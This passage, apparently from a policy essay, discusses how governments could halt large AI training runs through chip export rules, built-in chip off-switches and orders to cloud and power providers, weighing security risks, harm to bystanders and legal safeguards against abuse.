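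Chips outside the United States are harder to judge. The number in smaller countries is growing quickly, though their share of the total is still small. The November rule should slow this growth, but it could also reduce American leverage over time. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia depends on a supplier that the United States can threaten. If the rule forces the developer to use Chinese chips instead, the United States can't cut it off again. Barnett wants governments to encourage renting over direct sales to small buyers, partly because rented chips stay in large data centres where officials can find them.

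Barnett is less persuasive on timing. He concedes that nobody knows how much proliferation is too much and that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, and he concludes that they should act early. That is sensible for measures that impose little burden, such as keeping a register of large clusters. But the same reasoning would support acting immediately in any year, however burdensome the measure, so it doesn't help a government decide whether to require off-switches in every new chip.

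Governments can no longer stop people from using published models, and within a few years they will probably be unable to stop the training of models like today's. They should be able to interrupt the largest training runs for longer than that, especially when the developer rents its computing power.

### Security, bystanders and abuse

Chip makers object strongly to built-in off-switches. In August 2025 Nvidia published a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", in which its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a single point of control in a chip would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. The worry is reasonable, because anyone who stole the key that signs licences could run banned chips, and anyone who disabled the licensing service could, within a day, stop every chip that depended on it. The designers could divide the key among several organisations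 so that none could sign alone, but that would make the service more complicated and perhaps less reliable.

Off-switches would also give foreign buyers a reason to buy elsewhere. A few days before Reber's statement, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied existed. A German hospital or an Indian bank might not want hardware that Washington could turn off, particularly after what happened to Nayara.

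Orders to cloud and power companies raise fewer security problems, because these companies can already cut off service. The danger is to others who rely on the same data centre, which may run payroll systems, hospital records and government websites alongside an AI model. Closing the developer's account leaves those services running, but cutting the building's power disrupts them too. An authority should therefore order the account closed first, and order the power cut only if the cloud provider refuses to act or has lost control of its machines.

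This kind of order is very tempting to abuse. A government without a case against a developer could instead pressure the developer's suppliers, who have less reason to resist. Some suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also compete with their customers by developing their own models. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 led to the June shutdown. A supplier legally required to shut off a competitor may not check the order carefully for errors.

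Any law that created the power Perez proposes should therefore give the developer the same rights as if the order had named it directly. The developer should receive the order and its reasons as soon as its machines are off, and be able to challenge the order in court within days. The order should identify the accounts or machines it covers and have a time limit, as an order under the AI Kill Switch Act should. The law should protect the supplier from breach-of-contract claims for obeying the order, but not for cutting off more than the order requires.
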